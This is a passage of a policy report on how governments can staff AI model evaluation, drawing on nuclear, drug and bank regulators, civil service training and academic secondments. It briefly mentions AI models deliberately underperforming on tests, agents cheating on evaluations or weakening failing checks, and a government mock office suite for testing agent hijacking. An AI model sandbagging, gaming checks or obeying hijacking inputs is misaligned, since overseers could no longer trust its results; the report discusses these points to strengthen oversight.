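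New bank examiners alternate between classes and real examinations. They might start by checking whether a borrower can repay a loan and whether the bank has valued the collateral sensibly. Later they judge whether the bank has enough capital, how it would cope if depositors withdrew their money, and whether its managers understand the risks. They also learn to write findings that a bank's lawyers will read closely. Experienced examiners assess them throughout, and the final stage includes a formal test. By then most of them have helped examine many banks, including some in trouble.

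Banks have no practical way to refuse examination. Federal law lets examiners look into all of a bank's affairs and generally requires a full on-site examination every 12 to 18 months. Teams of examiners oversee the largest banks year-round.

Pay became a serious problem in the 1980s, when hundreds of savings institutions were failing and experienced examiners could earn more elsewhere. A 1989 law, the Financial Institutions Reform, Recovery, and Enforcement Act, freed the OCC, the FDIC and several smaller regulators from the ordinary federal pay scale. It also required them to keep their pay and benefits comparable so that they would not take staff from one another. The Federal Reserve was already outside the scale. The OCC charges the banks it supervises, the FDIC mainly uses deposit insurance premiums, and the Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income, so none of these three main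 regulators depends on annual appropriations.

These conditions are close to ideal for a technical regulator, yet Silicon Valley Bank still failed in March 2023. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose, and most of its deposits were too large for insurance to cover in full. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion in a day.

Seven weeks later, a review led by Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, found that supervisors had not fully understood how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew. But they had identified many problems. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as comparable banks. In 2021 supervisors had told it that its planning for a sudden loss of deposits was inadequate. In August 2022 they began preparing a formal agreement to require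 improvements, but they had not finished it when the bank failed.

Barr explained that after Congress loosened the rules for mid-sized banks in 2018, supervisors felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Staffing was also a factor, since the banking industry's assets grew by 37% between 2016 and 2022 while the Federal Reserve's supervisory headcount fell by 3%. Michelle Bowman, another Federal Reserve governor, objected that the review was the work of one board member and called for an independent one. But GAO examined the failure separately and also concluded that supervisors had found the problems and been too slow to escalate them.

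More expertise would have helped with the first failing, the supervisors' incomplete understanding of the bank, but much less with the second. Supervisors needed a rule that made inaction difficult, such as a deadline after which an unresolved finding automatically went to someone senior who had to act or explain in writing why not.

### How the cases compare

| | Nuclear power | Drug review | Banking |
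|---|---|---|---|
| **Funding** | Mostly industry fees, but Congress approves the budget | Company fees on top of a protected level of public money | Charges on banks, insurance premiums or the regulator's own income |
| **Pay** | Near the ordinary federal scale, with wider powers since 2024 | Special pay for doctors and scientists, extended in 2016 | Outside the ordinary scale |
| **Access** | Inspectors based at each plant | Companies submit patient records to get approval | Examiners can see all of a bank's affairs |
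| **Career ladder** | Courses, simulators and a qualification board | Specialist degree, then experience on review teams | Classes, supervised examinations and a commission |
| **Time to build** | 20 years inside the AEC, then six to put residents at every operating plant | Five years to add about 600 staff | Three to five years for each examiner |

Access seems to be the most important of these. A drug company hands over its raw data because it can't sell the drug otherwise, and a bank lets regulators inspect its records because the law requires it. Staff learn to recognize good evidence by reviewing a lot of evidence, including some that companies would have preferred to leave out. Higher pay can help the government recruit experts, but their knowledge will gradually become outdated if they have nothing to inspect.

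Funding still determines how many people can do the work. The FDA's experience suggests that fees can pay for a large increase in staff within the term of a single five-year law. It also matters who those staff report to. The AEC's safety engineers worked for people whose main aim was to build reactors, which created a conflict of interest. The US AI centre has a milder version of this conflict because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also promotes American AI companies.

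### Staff cuts since 2025

All three groups of regulators have since lost staff. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 audit, found that the NRC lost a net 500 or so people between July 2024 and June 2026. That is probably about a sixth of its workforce. Most of those who left retired voluntarily, and officials also blamed competition from industry.

The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new powers that it hardly used. The agency could hire some people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses for joining or for good performance. In two years it gave 18 employees performance bonuses totalling $335,000 but used neither the hiring nor the pay power. Officials cited a reorganisation and an unfinished planning tool for identifying skills shortages. GAO recommended finishing the tool and measuring whether the new powers work. A special pay law can change very little if nobody inside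 the agency has the time or a plan to use it.

AI may make up for some of the loss. Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said it has cut months off licensing reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). It should help most with reading and comparing long applications, and is less likely to replace an inspector who notices something odd in a control room.

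The NRC's workload is also growing as it rewrites much of its rulebook under an executive order, with 27 rulemakings and changes to 71 guidance documents. In a September letter, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked whether the agency had considered the combined effect on safety and how many staff hours each rule would take. It also asked for every formal objection that NRC employees had filed. An agency with fewer experienced staff is less able to notice when several changes that each look sensible would have a bad combined effect.

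In the spring of 2025, the health department announced about 3,500 job cuts at the FDA. It said that drug reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs, but reviewers depend on librarians, project managers and people who process data. Late that year, the Associated Press reported that the FDA's drug centre had lost more than 1,000 people through layoffs and departures.

The banking cuts affected entry-level as well as senior staff. Early in 2025 the FDIC withdrew job offers to more than 200 new examiners, and it later planned to cut its workforce by about 1,250, or roughly a fifth. The Federal Reserve's board planned to reduce its supervision staff by about 30% by the end of 2026. If examiners take around four years to train, losing a class of recruits in 2025 will cause a shortage of newly commissioned examiners in about 2029.

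The bank regulators had secure funding and good pay but still faced cuts. Funding from outside the annual budget protects an agency from Congress more than from its own leadership or the president.

### What does not carry over to AI

The most obvious difference is how quickly AI changes. A nuclear plant can run for more than 40 years, so an inspector who learns its design can use that knowledge for a whole career. An AI evaluator who began a four-year training programme at the end of 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, would be finishing about now, and nearly every model in the early lessons would be obsolete. A government could keep the bank examiners' mixture of classes and supervised practice, but it would have to certify people for particular tasks within months and retest them much more often than the NRC, which does so every three years.

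Drug reviewers also have an agreed standard of evidence. Since 1962, American law has required companies to show through proper trials that a drug works, and statisticians have spent decades arguing about what counts as a proper trial. AI evaluators have no comparable standard for deciding whether a model passes. They can show that a model broke into a simulated network, but there is no settled rule for what should happen next.

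Funding an AI regulator through fees would also be harder. Bank regulators spread their costs across thousands of banks, and the nuclear regulator spreads its costs across about a hundred power reactors. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so the regulator could face a large budget shortfall if one of them refused to pay or collapsed. General taxation would be a safer way to fund the core staff, with fees paying for extra testing when several models arrive at once.

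Special pay would help an AI centre less than it helped bank regulators. If a new law let the centre pay 50% above the ordinary federal ceiling, a senior specialist could earn about $293,000. That might attract a good security engineer or statistician, but it is less than a third of a senior researcher's pay at an AI company, so it would do little to help the centre hire experienced researchers from those companies.

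The raw-data method transfers better to AI evaluations, where the equivalent of patient records is the complete log of each run, including the instructions, the model's actions, the errors and the score. A government evaluator with those logs could check whether the company counted failed runs, helped the model or stopped the test too early.

Resident inspectors may be the best idea to borrow. Daily access to a company could teach government staff much of what is hard to learn outside a lab. Two inspectors at each of six companies would cost about $4.2 million a year at the $350,000 benchmark. They would need a legal right to be there and strict rules on secrecy, and they would need to move to another company much sooner than after seven years, perhaps after two. Rotation would reduce the risk that they become too friendly with the people they inspect and let them learn how several labs work,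 which few lab alumni have had the chance to do.

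## Training career civil servants to evaluate AI models

Career civil servants know how departments make decisions, often already have a security clearance, and are less likely than lab alumni to leave for an AI company. The training they need depends on the job. A policy adviser who reads evaluation reports needs a couple of months of part-time study. Someone who runs established tests needs months of technical training, and someone who designs new tests usually needs years of research experience.

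### Understanding a report

An official at this level should be able to read AISI's report on its Zero Energy cyber range and understand why a misconfigured router weakened one of the findings. This requires a rough idea of how language models work, what elicitation is, how much a dozen runs can prove, and why a model that fails a test may still be dangerous, but it doesn't require programming.

Imperial College London offers policymakers a course that runs one half-day a week for eight weeks, or roughly 30 hours, which is about the right length. It covers the safe use of AI in public services, so a testing body would want to replace some of that content with practice on real evaluation reports.

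General AI literacy schemes reach far more people but teach them much less. The US AI Training Act of 2022 requires the government to provide AI training for staff who buy and manage technology. The General Services Administration helps run the courses, and its *Empowering responsible AI* (2024) reports more than 14,000 registrations for 21 sessions in autumn 2024. The only result it reports is a 92% satisfaction rating. One of the three tracks was technical, but the CIO Council's *AI Training* describes the aim of similar sessions as awareness of technical concepts and risks.

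GSA also runs a harder course, *Mastering Agentic AI Systems*, for people who can already read technical material at an intermediate software engineering level. The cohort that began in July 2026 had nine weekly one-hour sessions. Participants earn credit by attending and submitting short quizzes, but their answers during the session don't have to be right, so the credit is evidence of little more than attendance.

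Britain has measured its mass training more carefully. Its annual One Big Thing scheme gives all civil servants the same subject to study, which in 2023 was data. The Cabinet Office's *Evaluating One Big Thing 2023* (2025) found that 42% of the civil service registered but only about 10% recorded the full seven hours of learning. In the one unit that took a test before and after the training, the average score rose from 6.3 correct answers to 6.9. There was no comparison group and participants chose whether to take the test, so this small gain may not be due to the training.

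The 2025 round of One Big Thing was about AI. When it began, only 28% of civil servants felt confident using AI at work, according to the Civil Service's *One Big Thing AI for All is live* (2025). The first part was a 15-minute module, according to *Part 1* by HMRC, the tax authority. National Technology News' *HMRC puts over 25,000 staff through AI training* reports that 13.2% of HMRC staff had completed it.

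InnovateUS, an American training project, has taught more than 250,000 public workers about AI, data analysis and design. Its first research report found encouraging gains in confidence. However, *From Curiosity to Capability*, an October 2026 Reboot Democracy article on the findings, acknowledges that the effect on everyday work is still unknown.

These schemes mostly teach officials to use AI, which is a sensible aim. No published study seems to show that any of them has produced a model evaluator, so governments shouldn't count their enrolments as technical capacity. The same caution applies to Britain's new National School of Government. The Cabinet Office's *Minister launches new campus for National School of Government* (2026) promises AI training from frontline tools to cloud engineering but does not mention evaluating models.

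### Running an established test

The best candidates to train as AI evaluators are the data scientists, statisticians and software engineers whom governments already employ. Britain's AI Accelerator trains data scientists as machine learning engineers in 12 weeks, according to Computer Weekly's *Government sends data scientists to AI school*. The Government Digital Service's *One year of AI Accelerator* (2026) reports that 49 people graduated in the programme's first year. A newer pathway trains data analysts as data scientists, so an analyst could in principle become a machine learning engineer in two steps. The Accelerator's final projects covered machine learning, chatbots and systems that look up documents before answering, so graduates know how to build with models but still have to learn how to test them.

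ARENA, an AI safety training programme based in London, covers much of what is missing. The *ARENA 8.0 Impact Report* describes a five-week course in summer 2026, with an optional first week on neural networks and a full week on evaluating language models. In the evaluation week, according to the *ARENA 6.0 Call for Applicants*, participants write their own multiple-choice benchmark, run it on current models using AISI's Inspect software, and then build AI agents and practise eliciting behaviour from them.

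The *ARENA 5.0 Impact Report* found that an earlier cohort's confidence in specific evaluation design tasks rose from 4.2 out of 10 to 9.0. Participants estimated that learning the four-week course's material alone would have taken them 9.3 weeks. Their confidence in evaluations generally rose only to 7.5, and self-ratings at the end of a course are weak evidence of skill. A longer option is the International Programme on AI Evaluation, a 150-hour course with 40 funded places, which an Effective Altruism listing advertised in late 2025.

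The AI Security Institute's job advertisement *Research Engineer, AISI* gives an idea of the standard these trainees would have to reach. Applicants need strong software engineering skills, practical experience with a machine learning framework such as PyTorch, and experience of running machine learning experiments at scale. The Accelerator and ARENA together take about four months and should provide the framework experience and some of the software engineering skills, but trainees can learn to run experiments at scale only by doing it.

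Civil servants can apply for the post on loan from their department, which would be a good way to finish the training. A data scientist who took both courses and then spent a few months on real tests under supervision could probably work independently after six to nine months. Someone who had never programmed would need well over a year.

### Designing a new test

The AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist, AISI* asks for a strong background in machine learning and evidence of research excellence, such as peer-reviewed publications. No short course provides that, but the research need not have been done at a frontier lab. The best evidence for this is NIST, the US measurement agency, whose career scientists have tested other people's technology for decades.

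NIST has compared search engines since 1992, speaker recognition systems since 1996 and face recognition systems since 2000. In the face recognition tests, developers submit compiled software and NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs the developers have never seen. In a 2019 study of 189 algorithms, many falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. NIST found this without any company explaining how its software worked.

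People who run evaluations for years learn to define a task so that every developer answers the same question, to keep test data secret, to calculate the uncertainty in the scores, and to keep them comparable from year to year. Mark Przybocki, who worked on the speaker recognition tests in the 1990s, now heads the division responsible for much of this work.

In July 2026 NIST launched a similar programme for current models, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). Under its road map (NIST, 2026), outside organisations can supply either a private dataset with a task attached or a model to test. NIST keeps the data in a closed environment so the answers can't leak into training data. It then publishes each model's scores with measures of uncertainty.

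AITE is still very small. It began with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics data and events in videos, and results from one model. NIST hopes to reach hundreds of tasks over four phases but has set no dates for them. The *AITE FAQ* warns against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

AITE's tests also have a gap, because they measure only how well a model does a useful job when its developer wants it to do well. A dangerous-capability test often has to get past a model's safeguards and account for the possibility that the model is deliberately performing below its ability. Measurement scientists would need help with both, which they could get from within their own agency. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) described how CAISI had built a mock office suite to see whether attackers could hijack AI agents, and a system that automatically searches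 for better attacks. The two groups appear in the presentation as separate units. Putting some of their people in the same teams would probably be the cheapest way for the United States to get more test designers.

### Keeping trained staff

Training makes officials more attractive to other employers. AI companies and independent evaluators want to hire data scientists who have spent a year on frontier evaluations. The pool of candidates is also shrinking, at least in the United States. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025, while agencies hired about 127,000.

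The skills also go out of date quickly. GDS launched a ten-week AI curriculum for civil servants in 2018, described in its *Apply for the new Emerging Technology Development Programme* (2018), and almost none of it can have been about the kind of model that evaluators test now. Even ARENA had no week on evaluating language models until 2024, according to the *ARENA 4.0 Impact Report*. AISI's *Careers* page says staff get five days a year for learning. That is too little by itself, but people who test new models every month learn most of what they need at work. Someone who returns to a department with no models to test will probably be out of date within a year or two.

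Ordinary civil service careers encourage that kind of move. British officials often have to change posts to get a significant pay rise, and most senior jobs involve managing people. At AISI, a research engineer at the lowest advertised level earns at least £85,000, but only £42,495 of this is base salary and the rest is a technical allowance. For a civil servant on loan to AISI, the allowance would presumably end with the loan, so someone who had just become a good evaluator would face a pay cut of about half on returning to their home department.

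One remedy is a technical career grade, which lets specialists earn more without becoming managers. AISI's top advertised level for research engineers pays up to £135,000, and its essential criteria don't include managing people. AISI's allowances have probably helped it recruit, but there seem to be no published figures on whether they make people stay longer.

Mahmood (2026) explains in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* that American agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary, or 50% with approval from the federal personnel office. Total pay normally can't exceed $250,600, so someone already at the $195,200 salary ceiling can receive a bonus of only 28%. Pay can go higher with special approval for critical positions. Mahmood wants agencies to use these powers more but offers no evidence that they help retain staff.

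Better evidence comes from two US Navy laboratories that replaced ordinary grades with broad pay bands in 1980. Government evaluators reported that the laboratories became better at keeping their strongest performers. NIST adopted a similar system in the late 1980s, which may be one reason its measurement scientists stay so long. But the Navy wasn't competing with employers who paid five times as much, so pay bands are likely to work better for statisticians and engineers than for people a frontier lab is trying to recruit.

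Training people in groups might help with staff rotation, and it costs little. The Accelerator's second cohort had 25 participants from 17 organisations, so most went back to workplaces with few or no fellow graduates. Departments can now pay for their own cohorts, and Northern Ireland's statistics agency was the first to do so. A testing body could train six people together and keep them on the same team for three years.

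### What AI agents change

AI agents now write much of the code that once made evaluation a specialist's job. GDS reports that in British government pilots on old software, AI-assisted tools took hours to finish work that people had expected to take weeks, and raised automated test coverage from 0% to 96%. CAISI used language models to generate thousands of realistic files for its mock office suite, which would have been tedious to write by hand. An official who can specify a test clearly can now ask an agent to build it, run it and chart the results.

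It is hard to tell whether the agent has built the right thing. Test coverage of 96% means that the automated tests ran nearly all the code, but they could still miss a wrong result. An evaluation can run without errors and still score every answer by the wrong rule. CAISI has published research on how agents cheat on standardised evaluations. An agent that builds an evaluation might take similar shortcuts, such as weakening a check that keeps failing.

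Several checks would catch most of these problems. The official can test the scoring program on answers known to be right or wrong, and confirm that a strong model beats a weak one. Someone should also read complete records of a few runs and mark a random sample of answers by hand. If they check 60 of 1,000 marks this way and find no errors, the true error rate is probably below 5%. An AI agent from the company under test shouldn't write or mark the evaluation, at least not without a second system from a different developer.

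Most of this work requires statistics, subject knowledge and skepticism. Governments should probably now give those qualities more weight than programming when they choose trainees. Agents help less with designing a new test. They can search earlier research and propose designs, but a person still has to judge whether a harmless task is a realistic enough substitute for a dangerous one.

### Cost, speed and depth

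The times below are estimates based on the courses and job requirements above.

| | Understanding a report | Running an established test | Designing a new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Starting background** | Policy official | Data scientist or software engineer | Research or measurement scientist |
| **Training** | About 30 hours | Four months of courses, then supervised tests | Practice in elicitation and current models |
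| **Time to useful work** | Two months, part-time | Six to nine months | Six months to a year, or many years from scratch |

Course fees are a small part of the cost. UPC School's *Postgraduate course in AI Engineering for Developers*, in Spain, costs €4,450 for 135 teaching hours, or about €33 an hour. A half-day AI literacy class for US federal staff from Management Concepts, a training company, costs much more per hour, at about $169 ($675 in total).

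Trainees' salaries are a far larger cost. Six months of training costs $175,000 in salary at the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post, although many trainees would be paid less. That adds about $58,000 to the cost of each useful year if the official stays for three years after training, or $175,000 if they leave after one.

For established tests, training civil servants is about as fast as hiring from the labs, which can take four months to a year for recruitment alone. Training is slower for new tests unless the government already employs staff like NIST's. In their first few years, trained officials probably can't judge a developer's safety argument from partial evidence. But one experienced evaluator can supervise several of them, so a government that trains its own staff may need only a few lab alumni.

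## Bringing in academics through joint appointments and temporary assignments

Career officials need years to learn how to design a new test, and universities already employ many people who can do it. Few professors will give up a permanent post to join a government team, so governments usually bring them in part-time or temporarily. A professor can split the week between the university and the government, take a year or two of leave, or give occasional advice.

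### The first academics at the British institute

AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce inside Britain's science department. When Ian Hogarth became its chair that June, the department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had paused a PhD to join. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that Yarin Gal, who led a machine learning group at Oxford, would become research director while remaining an associate professor there. David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, would help plan the research before the international AI summit that November.

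Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported that Krueger was returning to academia after six months. Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, joined to study how AI affects people and society, so two of the three research directors were now Oxford academics. Summerfield later co-wrote the institute's persuasion study in *Science*, which suited him well because cognitive scientists already run large experiments on human subjects.

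Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, became a senior adviser to the new US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and a Stanford programme helped pay for his leave. His main task was to bring in the views of non-profits and universities, according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). His appointment is therefore evidence that professors will take temporary government posts, but not that they can test models.

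### How British recruitment rules allow it

The British civil service normally has to fill posts by open competition, but a 2010 law lets the Civil Service Commission, which regulates recruitment, make exceptions. The commission's *Exceptions* lists ten kinds, two of which suit academics. One is secondment, in which the academic remains a university employee. The other is temporary appointment, in which the academic becomes a civil servant for a fixed period.

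Departments can approve most temporary appointments of up to two years themselves. They need the commission's prior agreement for very senior posts and for anyone on an equivalent salary, which starts at roughly £100,000. AISI pays some of its technical staff more than that, so it often needed this agreement.

AISI also needed quick permission to hire. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists expect to start work about a week after applying. In 2024 the commission and AISI began to pilot "class approvals", in which the commission agrees in advance to a type of role and a way of assessing candidates, including technical and behavioural interviews. AISI can then appoint people who fit without seeking approval for each one, and reports their names afterwards. The commission later raised the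 number of appointments it allowed and offered the same arrangement to other organisations.

AISI seems to use this freedom mostly to hire people outright. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 AISI appointees over about six months, all on 24-month temporary appointments. It also lists four professors on secondment to the Foreign Office. The list covers only well-paid posts, but *Appointments by exception since 4 July 2024*, a response from the science department (DSIT), also describes short-term technical appointments to AISI. To keep a well-paid appointee beyond two years, the institute has to get the commission's agreement or hold an open competition.

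### How American agencies borrow professors

The main American route for temporary assignments is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which covers staff of universities, state and local governments, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. The regulations, published online as the eCFR's *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* (2006), don't list companies as eligible organisations, so an agency can't use the act to borrow someone from a frontier lab. Some policy fellows also enter government through the act.

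*Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM), sets out the procedure for temporary assignments. An agency identifies a job and a person who has held a career post at a university for at least 90 days, which rules out students. The agency, the university and the professor then sign an agreement on duties, pay, conflicts of interest and the professor's right to return to the same or a similar job. They don't need OPM's approval. The professor can stay on the university payroll or take a temporary federal appointment, full-time or part-time. An assignment lasts up to two years, and the parties can extend it by up to two more. After four continuous years, the professor has to return to the university for at least 12 months before taking another assignment.

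The agency and the university negotiate who pays. The agency can pay all, some or none of the cost, though the guidance recommends that whichever side benefits more pay more.

Borrowed staff are subject to the same criminal conflict-of-interest laws as federal employees, and the laws cover their university's financial interests as well as their own. It is also a crime for them to disclose a company's confidential information. They may lead a project, but they can't carry out staff appraisals. Agencies are not supposed to offer them permanent jobs, so a professor who turns out to be an excellent evaluator will normally leave.

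Becoming a guest researcher is simpler and costs the government much less. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, gives guests access to its staff and equipment but normally doesn't pay them. In December 2025, CAISI invited experts to apply to be guest researchers. NIST says students can be guests too, so this route could be open to doctoral students whom the 1970 act excludes.

Secrecy limits what guests can work on. NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015) keeps them off projects that may involve another organisation's trade secrets unless NIST approves an exception. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the centre's agreements with Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, which cover tests of unreleased models that almost certainly involve trade secrets. A guest without an exception could still improve statistical methods or test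 downloadable models.

An agency can also appoint a professor as a special government employee for up to 130 days in any 365, with or without pay. That is enough to work full time for a 12-week summer and one day a week for the rest of the year. The main conflict-of-interest law still applies, so someone who consults for a lab can't test its models without a waiver.

### What one assignment costs

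The best evidence on cost comes from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research and borrows professors to help choose what to fund. In 2012, about 12% of its workforce was on assignment under the 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act, compared with less than 1% at five other science agencies. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Cost Associated with NSF's Use of Intergovernmental Personnel Act Assignees* (2013) found that each full-time assignee cost about $36,000 a year more than a permanent employee. Higher salaries accounted for about $16,000 of this, living or moving expenses for $8,000, and trips back to the university for $6,000.

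The extra cost was about 18% of a comparable permanent employee's salary and benefits. The salary part is probably too high, because the auditors counted the excess for assignees paid above the permanent average without subtracting the savings from those paid below it. But they also left out the administrative cost of replacing people so often.

AI professors would be among the more expensive assignees. GAO's *National Science Foundation* (2018) found that 63 of 162 assignees earned more than the $187,000 ceiling for senior federal executives. They averaged about $224,000, and more than half worked in the computing or engineering directorates. That average is roughly $300,000 in today's money, which is a reasonable salary to use in a worked example.

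The example below uses NSF's average benefit rate for assignees and the 10% contribution it began requiring from universities in fiscal year 2017. The living and travel costs are NSF's 2012 averages, adjusted for inflation. The last item is roughly what remains of the $350,000 benchmark for a technical post after salary and benefits.

| Item | Cost to the agency for one year |
|---|---|
| Salary | $300,000 |
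| Benefits at 31% | $93,000 |
| University's 10% share | −$39,300 |
| Living allowance | $30,000 |
| Trips back to the university | $10,000 |
| Office, equipment and support | $100,000 |
| **Total** | **$493,700** |

Even this total understates the cost of a full year's work. NSF let assignees spend up to 50 working days a year on their own research, and 93% of them took part in the program. If a year has about 230 working days after holidays and leave, a professor who used all 50 would work 180 for the agency. At that rate, 230 days of work would cost about $630,000, 80% more than the benchmark.

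The university saves cash. It pays the professor $393,000 and gets $353,700 back. If it hires lecturers for three courses at $15,000 each, its total cost for the year is $84,300 instead of the usual $393,000. But nobody else can easily supervise the professor's doctoral students or win the same grants. This loss may be why a department refuses the arrangement, and a larger reimbursement wouldn't make up for it.

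The wait before work starts depends mostly on the academic calendar. If the agency approaches the professor in January, the agreement and ethics review might take two months, but the professor teaches until May and may have promised to supervise students through the summer. A realistic start is late August, nearly eight months after the first conversation. A professor with a sabbatical already booked could start in about three months. A security clearance, if needed, might lengthen the wait in either case.

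### Turnover

NSF values its temporary staff for their fresh knowledge of research. The case for rotating staff is even stronger in AI, where knowledge goes out of date quickly. But NSF has also admitted that constant turnover makes it hard to hand work over smoothly. If a professor needs two months to learn the job and two to pass it on, a two-year assignment leaves 20 months of full work, minus the time spent on research.

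GAO also found that NSF had neither fully evaluated what its temporary staff contributed nor decided how many it wanted alongside permanent employees. Officials said the two groups did the same work in the same teams, which made it hard to evaluate them separately. NSF had relied on these assignments for many years by then, so a new testing body should probably decide at the start what it wants from its academics and keep a record of what they do.

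Visiting academics eventually leave, so permanent staff need to be responsible for whatever has to last, such as the test data, the software and the relationship with each developer. A professor who designs a test should write it up so that a colleague can run it next year. AISI had this problem early, when Krueger left after helping to plan the research.

### The European panel

The European Union has recruited academics as part-time advisers. Its scientific panel has 60 independent experts, who advise the EU AI Office and national authorities on how to evaluate general-purpose models and which of them pose systemic risks. The panel can also send the office formal alerts about dangerous models. Members serve renewable two-year terms. Most work in universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a Cambridge professor.

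The Commission was slow to set up the panel, taking about 15 months from the legal act to the announcement of members. It published the act in March 2025, opened applications in June and announced the members on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). By then, the Commission was only two months from gaining the power to fine developers. The panel has since shown that it can meet at short notice about current events. On 9 October 2026 it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how well people can monitor models, and on AI that improves itself.

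The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) offers pay only to members who take on a particular task for the AI Office, while the others just have their expenses covered. This arrangement suits a professor who can read a developer's report over a weekend and point out what is wrong with it. Building a cyber range takes months of full-time work, so the AI Office still needs its own staff or contractors to do it.

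### How independent academics are

A tenured professor doesn't need a job at a lab, and so is freer to annoy one than a lab veteran who expects to go back. But many AI professors have taken money from technology companies. In 2020, Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla examined the CVs of 135 AI faculty at Stanford, MIT, Berkeley and Toronto. They could work out the funding of 83, of whom 48 (58%) had received money from a large technology company at some point in their careers. The companies included Uber and several chipmakers, so this is only a rough guide to how many professors now depend on frontier labs.

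Consulting is common too. At NSF, 58 of the 184 assignees in the 2013 audit received compensation for consulting income they had given up, usually a few thousand dollars a year. They came from every science, and AI professors can presumably charge more.

Ties to former students may affect a professor's independence as much as money does. A professor who has supervised 20 doctorates in machine learning probably has friends at several labs, and current students may want jobs there. Ordinary declarations of employment, funding and investments don't capture these ties. The friendships can also be useful, because former students explain how things work at the labs.

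The usual reply is that academics can disclose their ties and stay out of related work. The European panel has fairly strict rules on this. Members can't work for an AI provider or have a contract with one during their term. They also declare jobs, consulting and research funding from the previous five years, including money that went to their institution, and the Commission publishes the declarations. Past ties don't disqualify anyone, and at least two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI.

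NSF's record suggests that such rules need someone to enforce them. Mervis's *New Inspector General Finds NSF Resistant to Oversight* describes an early case in which the agency broke its own rule against discussing possible grants with former staff for a year after they leave. According to the advocacy site InfluenceWatch, NSF's inspector general was still urging it in 2017 to ensure that temporary staff couldn't open proposals on which they had a conflict of interest. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Audit of NSF's Vetting Process* (2023) made five more recommendations about the assignments, and NSF accepted them all.

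Recusal is also harder in AI. NSF handles so many proposals that a professor with a conflict can pass one to a colleague and take another. A testing body deals with perhaps half a dozen frontier developers, so a professor with ties to one can still do most of the work, but someone with ties to three is hardly worth bringing in. Disclosure and recusal are probably enough for old or minor ties. For current consulting and lab funding, the European ban is safer. NSF once replaced up to $10,000 a year in lost fees, and a government could do the same where the losses are modest.

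### Whether academics know enough about current models

Most university groups lack the money for frontier training runs and have only customer access to closed models. How much this matters depends on the job. A psychologist who designs an experiment on persuasion, or a biologist who grades a model's laboratory advice, needs good access to the model but doesn't need to have trained one. But a professor who has to judge a developer's training run is at a real disadvantage.

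Joining a government testing body can close part of the gap between academics and lab researchers. In 2023 the British taskforce promised its researchers resources like those at a leading lab, including computing and deep access to models. An academic who can't get either at a university may find that a better reason to join than the salary. A few months of testing unreleased models would teach a good researcher what these models can do, but not how the labs trained them.

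Academics with current knowledge of frontier models are often less independent of the labs. Summerfield began collaborating with DeepMind when it was a small start-up, and that experience must have been part of his appeal. A government that refuses anyone with past lab ties will lose many of the academics who know most about frontier models. It makes more sense to accept some people with old ties and have colleagues with no lab ties check their conclusions.

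### Cost, speed and depth

The times and costs below are estimates, based on the examples above.

| Arrangement | Cost | Time to first useful work | Hardest task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time US assignment | About $630,000 per full working year | Five to ten months, including two to learn the job | Designing a new test |
| NIST guest researcher | Mainly office and support costs | Two to four months | Developing methods on downloadable models |
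| Part-time British post | Similar to AISI's other senior staff, in proportion to hours | Three to six months | Leading a research programme |
| EU panel member | Expenses, plus fees for particular tasks | 15 months to create the panel, then weeks | Criticising evidence that others have collected |

Full-time assignments take longer to arrange than a good lateral hire and can cost much more per day of work. They make most sense for a scarce specialist whom a government needs for one or two years. For a research leader, a half-time post lasting four years is usually better. It provides as much work as two years full-time, but the professor keeps supervising students, sees four generations of models instead of two, and is still there when the first tests need replacing.

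## Using policy fellowships and short government tours to bring in expertise

Most professors on loan to a government expect to go back to their universities, while policy fellowships attract scientists and engineers who are thinking about a career in government and want to try it for a year or two.

A non-profit usually runs the fellowship. It chooses the candidates, trains them and introduces them to offices that want help, and each office decides whom to take and what work to give them. US law generally bars outsiders from topping up a federal employee's salary, so many fellows in agencies stay on the non-profit's payroll and are lent to the agency, some of them under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which agencies also use to borrow professors.

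Fellows brief their bosses, write questions for hearings and draft bills or rules. They aren't supposed to exercise government authority, for example by awarding a contract or fining a company. A fellow in a testing team could probably evaluate a model but couldn't decide to restrict it. Fellows can still have a lot of influence, because they may be the only people in the office who understand the subject.

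### Three established programmes

The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large scientific society, has sent fellows to Washington since 1973. Most work in federal agencies, which pay for them, and a smaller group works in Congress. TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its *Where They're Serving* describes a 2026 cohort of 15, with backgrounds including data science and defence technology.

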